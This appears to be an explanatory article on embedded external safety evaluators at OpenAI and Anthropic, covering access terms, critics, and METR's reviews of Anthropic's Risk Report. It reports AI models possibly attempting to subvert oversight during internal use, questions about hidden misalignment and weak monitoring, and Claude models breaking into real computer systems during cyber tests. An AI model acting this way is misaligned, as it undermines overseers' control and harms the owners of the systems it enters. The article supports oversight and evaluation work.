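Some of Transluce's terms come close to what the open letter asked for. Transluce has editorial control, accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

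### The critics and OpenAI's reasons

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because they reveal what an outsider has overlooked. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

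OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can use a procedure to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

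Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies have reasons for caution, since an evaluator on site may come across trade secrets by accident, a damaging finding could lead to lawsuits, and helping evaluators takes time away from other work. They recommend supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and requiring a gap before they work for a competitor. These measures would address most of the risk without restricting evaluators to an approved list of employees they may talk to. Such a list is harder to defend than keeping evaluators out of Slack, where much of the content has nothing to do with safety, because it lets the company influence whom evaluators hear from.

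Full access would not settle every question either. One claim Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this, but finding none would not prove it. If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, for example, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A million transcripts could therefore still contain up to about 300 attempts, or more if the evaluators missed any in the transcripts they read.

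Evaluators' findings must also have consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the results don't affect decisions about development. GovAI's researchers therefore want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response. They propose that serious unresolved concerns go to the board and, in time, that the worst cases go to a government body. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce includes the board committee, but its published terms include no government body.

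### What METR learned from deeper access

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show what evaluators can learn from private information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. It claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely, partly because Anthropic had not seen it in earlier models. The second claim also relies on a comparison with predecessors, but of behaviour instead of test scores.

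In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new arrangement, and they were not embedded evaluators. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

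Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The conclusion about the July models rested on their limited capabilities. Safety that came from good training or strong safeguards might carry over to the next version, but developers are trying to make models more capable and, by METR's own measurements, are doing so quickly. The conclusion is therefore weak evidence about models released in November, and evaluators need to check again after each substantial improvement.

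After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check this conclusion because they can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to be lenient.

For a second review, in November, Anthropic gave METR much more information than before, including the private report and extensive other data about how AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information,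 but METR could now disclose that information had been redacted and say whether any finding depended significantly on it.

METR could reach a better-informed conclusion than in October but could not show readers much of the evidence for that conclusion, because Anthropic had heavily redacted the accompanying assessment of its research speed.

Preparing for an outside evaluator can uncover a problem. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff who were assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth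 break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
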